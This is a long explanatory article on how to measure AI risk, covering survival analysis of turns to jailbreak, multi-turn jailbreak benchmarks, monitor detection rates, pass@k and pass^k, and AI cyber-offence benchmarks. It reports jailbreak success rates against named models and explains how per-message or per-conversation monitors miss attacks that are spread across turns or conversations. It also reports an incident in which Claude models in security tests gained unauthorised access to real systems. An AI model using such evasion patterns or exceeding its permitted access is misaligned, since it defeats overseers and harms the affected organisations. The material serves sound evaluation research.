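| 3 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 48% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 42% |

The hazard at a turn is the chance that a conversation that has reached that turn produces a jailbreak there. It is the number of jailbreaks at that turn divided by the number of conversations still running. Survival is the chance that a conversation gets past that turn without any jailbreak so far. It is the product of the chances of getting past each turn up to that point. After turn 4, survival is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.42. This calculation is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, and plotting survival at each turn gives the survival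 curve.

The two crashed conversations count in the first two rows and then drop out. If the tester had counted them as reaching the end without a jailbreak, survival would have been 9 in 20, or 45%. If the tester had excluded them entirely, it would have been 7 in 18, or 39%.

The median time to jailbreak is the first turn at which survival falls to 50% or below, which here is turn 3. The median of the eleven jailbreaks alone is turn 2. The difference is small here because more than half of the conversations ended in a jailbreak, but it can be very large when few do.

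The method works only if the conversations that dropped out were no more or less likely to break than the others. Random crashes meet that condition, but it fails if a tester cuts off conversations just as they start to go badly. The last rows of any such table are also uncertain because few conversations remain. Seeing no jailbreak in seven conversations at turn 5 is compatible with a true hazard as high as 35% at that turn.

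### Two models with the same median

Topol (2026) applied this method to three small, older models in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*. He sent each of 60 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, up to ten times without changing the wording, stopping early if a judge model found a jailbreak.

| Model | Prompts that broke | Reported median | Unbroken after 5 attempts | Unbroken after 10 attempts |
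|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 of 60 | 2 | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 2 | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 4 of 60 | 6 | 97% | 93% |

About half the prompts eventually worked on Phi-3, compared with one in ten on Llama, even though the two models have the same median number of turns to jailbreak.

A true median of 2 would mean that at least half of the prompts had broken by the second attempt. Only six prompts ever broke on Llama, so its 2 must be the median of those six. Phi-3's true median is from 6 to 10 attempts, because 57% of prompts were still unbroken after five attempts and 48% after ten. On Llama and Qwen, fewer than half of the prompts broke within ten attempts, so their true medians are known only to be more than ten.

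The breakdown by subject has the same flaw in a worse form. For misinformation prompts, Topol gives medians of 1 for Phi-3, 7 for Llama and 8 for Qwen and treats them as survival times. Llama's 7 comes from the one prompt out of 20 that broke it. The 19 that never broke it are better evidence of its resistance. A log-rank test, which compares the full survival curves instead of the medians, finds a clear difference between Llama and Phi-3 (p < 0.0001) but not between Llama and Qwen (p = 0.48).

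Topol also counts fresh attempts, not turns. Each attempt began in an empty conversation, so earlier attempts could not have weakened the model's safeguards. He nevertheless describes attempts 1 to 6 on Phi-3 as a window in which the safeguards weaken, and suggests that resetting the context might help, although his experiment already reset it for every attempt.

A simpler explanation for Phi-3's falling hazard is that some prompts jailbreak it more easily than others. If half of the prompts work 50% of the time and the other half never work, the hazard is 25% at the first attempt, 17% at the second and 10% at the third, though no prompt's chance of working has changed. The easy prompts tend to succeed early, so the hard ones make up a growing share of those left. Topol suggests that a model with a high but rapidly falling hazard may suit brief, monitored interactions. That seems backwards,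 because a brief interaction consists of the early attempts, when such a model is most likely to fail.

For real turns, the closest parallel is a study of wrong answers. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models factual questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and then pushed back for up to eight turns. They measured how long it took each model to first abandon its correct answer. Across 36,951 turns, an abrupt change from one prompt to the next was associated with a sharply higher hazard of abandoning the answer. A larger total amount of change was associated with a lower hazard, which they attribute to the model adapting. Selection may explain part of the lower hazard, since only conversations that last can accumulate much change. Safeguards against harmful requests may not follow the same pattern.

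### A lower bound with a guarantee

A survival curve describes a whole set of prompts, but a firm setting a usage limit might prefer a number for an individual prompt, such as "this one will probably produce at least 40 safe replies before an unsafe one". *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a lower bound, with a statistical guarantee, on the number of replies a model generates to a prompt until one is unsafe.

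Rare failures are hard to detect from a few replies. If a prompt produces an unsafe reply once in a million tries, ten replies will almost certainly all be safe. But a prompt with a 26% chance of an unsafe reply will also produce ten safe replies about one time in twenty, so ten safe replies aren't enough to tell the two prompts apart with much confidence.

First, a statistical model predicts a lower bound for each prompt on how many replies it will take to get an unsafe one. The prediction may be poor, so the researchers check it on a separate set of prompts. They assign each prompt a maximum number of replies in advance and generate replies until one is unsafe or the maximum is reached. Then they estimate how often an unsafe reply came before the predicted bound. They can check this only on prompts whose maximum was at least as high as the bound, so they give each of those prompts more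 weight. For example, if a prompt had a one-in-two chance of getting a high enough maximum, a failure on it counts double. Finally, they choose the highest bounds that keep the estimated share of prompts with an unsafe reply before the bound within a target, such as 10%.

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the prediction model, but it includes an allowance for error that shrinks as more prompts are checked and grows with the largest weight. For a target of 90%, with 1,000 checked prompts and a 10% tolerance for an unlucky sample, the formula guarantees that about 73% of bounds hold if the largest weight is 2, but only 21% if it is 10. Actual performance can be much better than these worst cases, but they explain why Davidov and colleagues put so much effort into dividing up the testing budget. In their experiments with Llama 3.2 and prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the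 optimised division gave more informative bounds than the simpler methods.

Even if the 90% guarantee is met exactly, it is an average over prompts. If one prompt in ten were dangerous, the bounds could fail on every dangerous prompt, hold on every harmless one, and still meet the guarantee.

The method can also cover conversations, because it allows each reply to depend on the earlier ones. An attacker can therefore rewrite the message after every refusal without breaking the guarantee. But the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those in the data, so it doesn't hold if the attacker switches to a kind of attack that was missing from the data. The tester must also fix each limit before seeing the replies. These conditions are reasonable for a customer-service bot with steady traffic, but determined attackers are unlikely to keep to the kinds of attack in the data.

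Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent*, adapted the approach to agents whose tasks arrive one after another. They set an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent needs to succeed and adjust it after each task. If a run stops before the bound, nobody knows whether the bound would have held. Counting every such run as a miss makes the bounds too high, and ignoring the unseen misses makes them too low. So they randomly choose which runs to continue until the bound and give extra weight to the misses they find. They tested the method on ordinary work such as fixing software, not on attacks. A defender usually needs a lower bound instead, because the concern is an attacker who succeeds early.

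### How much searching the attacker may do

A model's resistance in a test also depends on how much searching the test allows. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published attack methods on 159 HarmBench requests. They first ran each method with the settings from its own paper and up to 50 queries. They then gave all five the same limits of ten queries, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also regraded the results, counting a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the attack success rates against GPT-5, the newest of the four target models.

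| Attack method | Own budget, own judge | Common budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Common budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

CoA jailbroke GPT-5 on four requests in five under its own rules, but on only one in nine under the common rules. FITD fell from second place to last, almost entirely because of the judging. Crescendo rose from last to second, though it did no better under the common rules, and on the three older target models it rose from fourth to first.

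The last column is the fairest comparison of the methods, but it doesn't predict what an attacker could do. Requiring three judges to agree will reject some real jailbreaks. Banning restarts also hurts XTeaming more than Crescendo, because XTeaming works partly by restarting with a new plan, which a real attacker is free to do. A buyer comparing two models needs results from the same attack, budget and judge, but estimating how long one model would withstand attacks requires results from the largest attack budget anyone has tried.

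### One message against many

A test that sends each harmful request once may miss what a persistent user could get. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reported that human testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks below 10%. But the testers were people rather than a program, so the extra messages may not explain the whole difference.

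Conley and Chang (2026) tested each of 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks. Their report, *Proprietary Problems*, comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
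| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

Eight of the 15 models differ by more than 15 points between the single-turn and multi-turn tests, so a good single-turn score is weak evidence that a model will resist a persistent user. Results also depend on the model's settings. Turning on reasoning cut one Grok model's multi-turn jailbreak rate by 45 points.

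However, the size of the change does not measure the effect of extra turns. If the multi-turn test had opened with the same prompts and counted a jailbreak at any turn, the extra turns could only have added jailbreaks, apart from chance. The 35-point fall for the Amazon Nova models must therefore come from different requests, different attacks or a different way of counting. Conley and Chang also count attacks, about 4.8 per conversation, so their multi-turn rate is not the share of conversations that contained a jailbreak. Attacks within one conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margins of error are wider than a calculation that treats the 466 attacks as independent would suggest.

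Extra turns help an attacker by building up a history that may make a refusal less likely and by providing more chances for a lucky reply. Some evidence suggests that much of the benefit comes from the extra chances. Zhang, Wei and colleagues compared a method that prepares a list of different strategies with one that reruns a single strategy and lets randomness vary the wording. The single strategy succeeded sooner, and the two methods ended up about equally successful. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that on average about half of the messages in a successful attack were enough to get the same result in a new conversation.

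That second finding needs some care because the deleted messages may have been necessary for discovering the ones that worked. The researchers also tried several shortened versions of each attack, with new replies each time, so some versions may have passed by luck. A tester could separate the effect of conversation history from luck by comparing a ten-turn conversation with ten fresh single messages aimed at the same goal. If both worked equally often, "turns to jailbreak" would measure little more than the number of attempts.

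### Which turn counts

A judge must read every reply to measure the number of turns to a jailbreak. If a model complies with a harmful request at turn 3 but refuses at turn 7, the last turn, a judge who reads only the final reply records a failed attack, while one who reads every reply records a jailbreak at turn 3. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score, one based on the final turn alone and one that counts a jailbreak at any of the first ten turns. Judging every reply is the right approach for an agent, because a refusal at turn 7 doesn't reverse a payment made at turn 3.

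Reading every reply gives the judge more chances to be wrong, though. If a judge mistakes 2% of safe replies for jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, it will report a jailbreak in 18% of ten-turn conversations where every reply is safe. This especially affects survival analysis, because the first false alarm ends the conversation and is recorded as a failure. The judge in Topol's study disagreed with human labels on 17% of 749 test cases, and it assessed up to ten replies per prompt.

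The bias grows if the attacking program uses the judge's verdict to decide when to stop, because the program then continues until the judge reports a jailbreak, whether or not one has occurred. Feng, Liu and colleagues point out that this inflates success rates, especially when the same judge also does the final scoring. Using a separate judge for the final score removes much of the inflation.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) scores how far the model complies in each round, instead of looking for a single moment of jailbreak. These scores can reveal a gradual rise in compliance that a yes-or-no verdict would miss, but someone still has to decide how much compliance is too much.

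### Putting a price on persistence

An attack that works at once is more worrying than one that needs 200 queries, but an ordinary success rate counts them equally. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a discounted score called ASR_STEP. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − c × (K / N)²

where K is the number of queries after the first, N is the maximum number of extra queries, and c is a penalty that the tester chooses. They set c to 0.2, so even a success on the very last query scores 0.8.

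The results depend heavily on that choice. Menon and Cheng tested PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt up to 20 times, on three older models. The formula lowered PAIR's success rates by exactly one fifth, from 17% to 13.6%, from 31% to 24.8% and from 60% to 48%. PAIR used its whole budget in every run, so K equalled N and the formula multiplied each rate by 0.8. The drops for PAIR range from 3.4 to 12 points only because the starting rates differ, but Menon and Cheng take this range as a sign that a step means something different for different methods.

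The choice of c can even decide which attack scores higher. On Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded on 31% of requests and the single-query method PAP on 25%. With c at 0.2, PAIR's score drops to 24.8%, just below PAP's. With any c under about 0.19, PAIR would still have scored higher, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer 0.20 to 0.19. A survival curve over queries would give the same information without the penalty, and readers could then apply whatever penalty fits their own situation.

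### Expert hours

Official testers often report time instead of turns. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours (Davies, 2025). The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

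The hours needed to find a jailbreak are a different measure from the number of turns needed to use it. The UK government's press announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the testers were looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's rules. Finding one may take seven hours, but using it afterwards may take one message. The first attacker spends those hours only once, and if he publishes the method, the next attacker needs almost no time until the developer fixes the flaw.

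The figure also applies only to the request it was measured on. Davies reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a developer can protect a few subjects strongly and leave the rest easy to break. Fraudulent refunds at a wholesaler are unlikely to be strongly protected. A buyer also can't assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak, because capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance in the institute's data.

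Expert hours are a sensible unit as long as experts do the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so seven expert hours can't be treated as the minimum a jailbreak takes. Reports that give a figure in hours also need to give the number of testers, their tools and what they already knew. If a team gave up without success, its hours are a censored result.

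### When a longer conversation helps the defender

If nobody is watching, a jailbreak that needs 20 turns takes the clerk longer than a quicker one but causes the wholesaler the same loss. Menon and Cheng justify their penalty by arguing that each extra query gives the deployed system another chance to detect the attack and intervene. They did not test a detector, although their argument depends on having one.

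Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each hostile message, independently of the others, and blocks the account as soon as it catches one. An attack that needs 2 messages gets through 81% of the time, and one that needs 20 gets through only 12% of the time. The extra turns make the system much safer in this case, but without a monitor both attacks get through every time.

Blocking an attack is as important as detecting it. If the alarm goes into a log that the office manager reads on Fridays, a 20-message attack on a Tuesday will be over days before the manager learns of it. The manager might still recover the money, but could not recall a leaked customer list. The monitor also has to track each person across conversations. The clerk who used nine queries never went beyond four turns in any one conversation, so a monitor that started over with each conversation would have had less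 evidence.

Checking every message also produces false alarms for honest users. If the same monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, it will raise an alarm in 18% of honest 20-message conversations, and blocking all those accounts would soon make the agent useless. A monitor that considers the conversation so far may do better than one that judges each message alone. Li, Krishnan and Padman built one that flagged most of the failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alarms. However, their users followed eight fixed patterns of pressure, and none of the users was trying to avoid the monitor.

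## What is pass@k, and how does the number of attempts change a score?

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k fresh attempts. It can rise steeply with k even though the agent stays the same. An agent with a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt has an 83% chance of completing it at least once in five.

### From one program to a hundred

Pass@k comes from research on models that write computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Kulal and colleagues (2019), who had a model write k programs for each problem, ran them against a set of tests, and counted the problem as solved if any of the programs passed. Chen and colleagues used the measure to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on a set of 164 short problems called HumanEval. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one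 program per problem and 70.2% with 100. Those scores are dated, but the method of calculation is still standard, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches it unchanged.

Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem, counted the successes, and used the same 200 results to calculate pass@k for any k up to 100. Making exactly k attempts per problem is a wasteful way to measure pass@k, because each group of k attempts shows only whether at least one succeeded.

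### Ten attempts, three successes

Suppose a tester lets the wholesaler's agent try one task ten times, and it succeeds three times. The tester wants to know pass@5. Any five of the ten attempts are a fair sample of five fresh attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures. So 21 of the 252 groups, or 8.3%, contain no success, and the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7%. For n attempts with c successes, the formula is

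pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k contains a success, and the formula gives 100%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is correct for the true p, but the tester has only an estimate of p, and the errors in that estimate don't cancel out. Plugging in the observed success rate of 0.3 seems simpler than the previous method and gives 83.2% for k = 5. The table shows what each method gives when the agent's true success rate is exactly 30%, which makes the true pass@5 83.2%.

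| Successes in ten attempts | How often this happens | Formula | Plugging in the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 23% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 27% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 or more | 5% | 100% | 99% or more |
| Average over many tests | | 83.2% | 76.0% |

With three successes, plugging in gives the right answer and the formula's answer is too high. But the agent gets exactly three successes in only about a quarter of tests. One success fewer lowers the plugged-in figure by 16 points, while one more raises it by only 9, so plugging in gives too low a figure on average. The formula's errors cancel out on average because each group of k attempts has a probability of (1 − p)^k of containing only failures, so the average share of groups without a success is also (1 − p)^k.

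The bias from plugging in shrinks as the number of samples per problem grows, so it can distort comparisons between models sampled different numbers of times. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, another code-writing model, used 200 samples per problem for open models but only 20 for models they reached through a paid service. If two models each completed a task 10% of the time, the true pass@10 for both would be about 65%, but plugging in would give about 64% on average with 200 samples and 57% with 20. At k = 1 the two methods agree, so the bias arises only when k is greater than 1.

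An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the table, the formula's estimate rises from 77.8% with two successes to 97.6% with four. *Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, argues that the measure often produces unstable and misleading rankings when there are few attempts. It proposes instead estimating the underlying success probability and reporting a range of plausible values. Averaging over many tasks also steadies the score, but a small lead on a short test is weak evidence of a real difference.

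### The same average, different agents

Suppose agent A has a 10% chance of completing each task in a test set on any attempt, while agent B always completes the same tenth of the tasks and never completes the rest. The last column of the table gives pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure for agents that need to be reliable.

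| | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of ten (pass@10) | All ten (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Agent B | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both agents succeed on 10% of single attempts but have different pass@10 scores, so pass@10 can't be calculated from that average alone. Using the average as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, and gives the highest pass@k possible for that average.

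Real test sets fall somewhere between A and B. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single program from Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of passing. Calculating pass@10 for each problem and then averaging gives 63%, because ten attempts almost guarantee a pass on the easiest problem but raise the chance on the hardest to only 5%. Calculating pass@10 from the average chance of 36% would give 99%. On the full set, Codex solved 70.2% of the problems in 100 attempts, whereas a calculation from its 28.8% average would predict practically all of them. Testers therefore have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging.

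Very hard tasks are difficult to tell from impossible ones. On a task with a 0.5% success rate, ten attempts will all fail 95% of the time, giving a score of zero. A hundred attempts would succeed at least once 39% of the time. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, reduces the number of attempts needed by using results from all tasks to estimate how success probabilities vary between them. For a task with no successes yet, the estimate depends heavily on what the researchers assume about that variation.

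### Succeeding every time

The tester can estimate pass^k from the same record of attempts, as C(c, k) / C(n, k). This is the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. An agent that succeeds in nine attempts out of ten has an estimated pass^5 of 126/252, or 50%.

Yao and colleagues tested agents on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, with another model playing the customer. The task stayed the same in each attempt, but the customer's wording varied. GPT-4o, the best model they tested in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was higher because the model could complete some tasks nearly every time.

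*Intelligence Benchmarking*, a methodology page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists two successors of τ-bench among its legacy evaluations. Researchers still use the original to study consistency, as in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). A high pass^k on τ-bench would not show that an agent is safe, because the test checks only the final database and the information given to the customer. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's rules by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

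*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between current models getting something right once and getting it right every time. The Google DeepMind test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. A model attempts each question four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

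The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the family measures, they scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged only 85.8% when every try had to succeed. Among 12 selected models, at-least-once scores ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while every-time scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so the at-least-once scores alone would make the models look about equally good.

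The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of questions right on a single try and all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. If an office agent showed the same pattern, the wholesaler could find the few kinds of job it gets wrong and give them to a person.

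The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so one person answering 16 questions per family would probably also fall well short of a perfect score. Kelly and colleagues left out tools and long tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not a harness.

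Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try can still fail most multi-step tasks, because small errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, an agent would fail just over half of 23-step tasks if errors were independent and it never corrected one. The clustering in the exam makes independence doubtful, so an agent could finish most long tasks and repeatedly fail the same few.

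### Brooker's objection

Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that pass@k makes poor agents look good. His example is a twenty-sided die that passes if it lands on one particular face. Its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%, but it still passes only 5% of the time. He calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving", since each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by the same fraction. He thinks a fairly low k is usually enough to make anything look good. He prefers pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because people think an agent that succeeds once in ten tries is junk, and they often need several steps to work in a row.

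His objection is right for most office work, but a large k doesn't make every system look good. Agent B scores 10% however many attempts it gets, and Codex still failed on about 30% of problems after 100 attempts. Pass^k is just as sensitive to the choice of k, but it falls as k rises. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^100 of only 37%. The choice of k should match real use, meaning the number of attempts allowed for pass@k or the number of successes in a row required for pass^k.

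Brooker says "mostly" because he allows an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no humans in the loop. For those tasks, extra attempts can make failure exponentially rarer while the cost rises only in proportion to the number of attempts. He wants anyone who reports pass@k to justify it each time.

### When one success is enough

The task doesn't have to be simple for pass@k to be a suitable measure. A very hard problem also qualifies if a program can check the answer cheaply. Pass@k describes what someone can get from an agent in k independent attempts if three conditions hold:

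- One success is enough, and further successes or failures don't change its value.
- The person can recognise a success among the k results.
- The person can afford the failures, meaning that the attempts and any damage they do cost less than the success is worth, and no failure prevents the remaining attempts.

A programmer with good tests and a spare computer meets all three. Someone trying to break into a computer often meets them too, though a failed attempt may set off an alarm. The wholesaler doesn't meet them when it refunds a customer. An agent that gets the refund right 30% of the time averages 2.3 failed attempts before its first success. If each failure sent £86 to the wrong person, the wholesaler would lose about £200 before Whitlock got her money.

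The condition about recognising a success is easy to overlook, because testers usually have an answer key that users lack. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. They compared this with a more realistic way of choosing, using Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training. A single program solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 programs per problem, at least one passed for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it passed for 44.5%, a gain of only about a sixth of what the oracle achieved.

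The success rate of the chosen attempt, often called best-of-k, cannot exceed pass@k and may be far below it. Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 5% chance of being right, as with Brooker's die, and a checking program accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the checker will accept 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones on average. A user who takes the first accepted answer will be right 34% of the time, even though the agent's pass@100 is 99.4%. Allowing more attempts would not raise that 34%, but a checker that accepted 1% of wrong answers would raise it to 84%.

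### Attempts that learn from failure

Pass@k is calculated as if the agent learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real programming involves trying approaches and fixing bugs, which many separate samples only approximate. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success at first, and each failure raises that chance by 10 percentage points. It would succeed within five attempts 85% of the time, compared with 41% if it learned nothing. Remembering failures could also lower the chance of success, for instance if the agent kept patching a hopeless approach instead of starting again. So pass@k could be too low or too high for an agent that remembers its earlier attempts.

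The formula for pass@k doesn't work for such an agent, because a fifth attempt after four failures is not interchangeable with a first attempt. The tester has to run whole sequences of attempts and record when each one first succeeds. The survival table for turns to jailbreak works here too, with attempts in place of turns. Customer service agents may not need this kind of test. Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failure and tries again, on the grounds that a real agent gets only one chance to serve the customer.

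Extra attempts help only if they differ. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, depended on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when k is large because pass@k needs only one to be right. A tester who measures pass@100 at the best temperature for a single attempt may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

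An agent can try several times within a single attempt. If it has a command line, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the bug. Yao and colleagues allowed at most 30 actions per attempt. A tester who allowed 300 might get a higher pass@1 from the same model, so pass@k, like the unsafe tool-call rate, depends on this limit.

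## What does pass@k show about an AI system's ability to attack computers?

Pass@k is often a useful measure for attacks on computers, so developers and government testers give an agent a target to break into and count how often it succeeds within k attempts.

### How a security test runs

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams race to break into deliberately flawed systems. The flag is a secret string that a team can get only by solving the task, so it proves success. In Cybench, an AI agent takes the team's place and works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment that holds the task's files and some standard security tools. Any server the task involves runs in another container on the same private network. The agent sends commands and reads their output until it submits an answer or runs out of steps.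 A program then compares the answer with the flag.

Checking a flag is much easier than judging whether an email was harmful, but a broken task can still lower an agent's score and make the agent look weaker than it is. Zhang, Perry and colleagues therefore wrote a working solution for every task, which a program runs to confirm that the task can be solved.

Tests based on real software need a different kind of proof. CyberGym contains 1,507 past flaws in real programs. The agent reads a description of one flaw and has to write code that makes the program crash. The crash counts only if the repaired version of the program doesn't crash too, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI. This rule stops the agent from getting credit for accidentally triggering a different flaw.

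The isolation sometimes fails. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. The models were running without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's products, which is standard for security tests.

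### From eleven minutes to a perfect score

Cybench rates the difficulty of each task by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the best agents in 2024 solved only tasks that had taken people 11 minutes or less.

Less than two years later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% with one attempt per task. *Section 3*, an online summary of the security chapter in Anthropic's April 2026 system card, says the company ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its testing infrastructure. AI World reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had also reached about 100%, but with 30 attempts per task, so the two models would have looked equally capable at k = 30.

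CyberGym is close to its ceiling too. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives scores of 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. With 1,507 tasks, the margin of error on that gap is about 2.6 points, so the 1.8-point lead could be chance. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the true ceiling is below the 95% this implies. When any crash counts as a success, the strongest models succeed more than 95% of the time, so many of their remaining failures may be crashes caused by a flaw other than the one described, a difference that wouldn't matter to a real attacker.

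By September 2026, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported newer security tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, instead of Cybench and CyberGym. ExploitBench and ExploitGym require the agent to use a known flaw to gain control of a program, not just crash it. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* relays scores on both tests and on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. In the table, a dash marks a detail not given with the score.

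| Test | Model | Score | Attempts per task | Budget | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 1 | Default effort | Not blocking |
| Cybench | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 100% | 30 | – | – |
| CyberGym | Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | 1 | Default effort | Not blocking |
| CyberGym | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | – | – | – |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | – | – | – |
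| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | – | – | Off |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | – | – | Off |
| SRE-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 1 | – | Off |
| SRE-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 4 | – | Off |

The budget column is nearly empty, although a limit on steps or tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) can matter as much as the number of attempts. Readers also can't use the table to rank the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies have released successors since September.

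### The same agent at different values of k

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of attempts behind several published security scores, and Epoch AI gives the number for others. The last column of this table shows the score an imaginary agent would get on each test if it had a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt.

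| Test or report | k | Score of the imaginary agent |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tasks | 1 | 10% |
| Original Cybench study | 3 | 27% |
| NYU CTF, a set of university-level tasks | 5 | 41% |
| Anthropic's test on financial contracts, SCONE-Bench | 8 | 57% |
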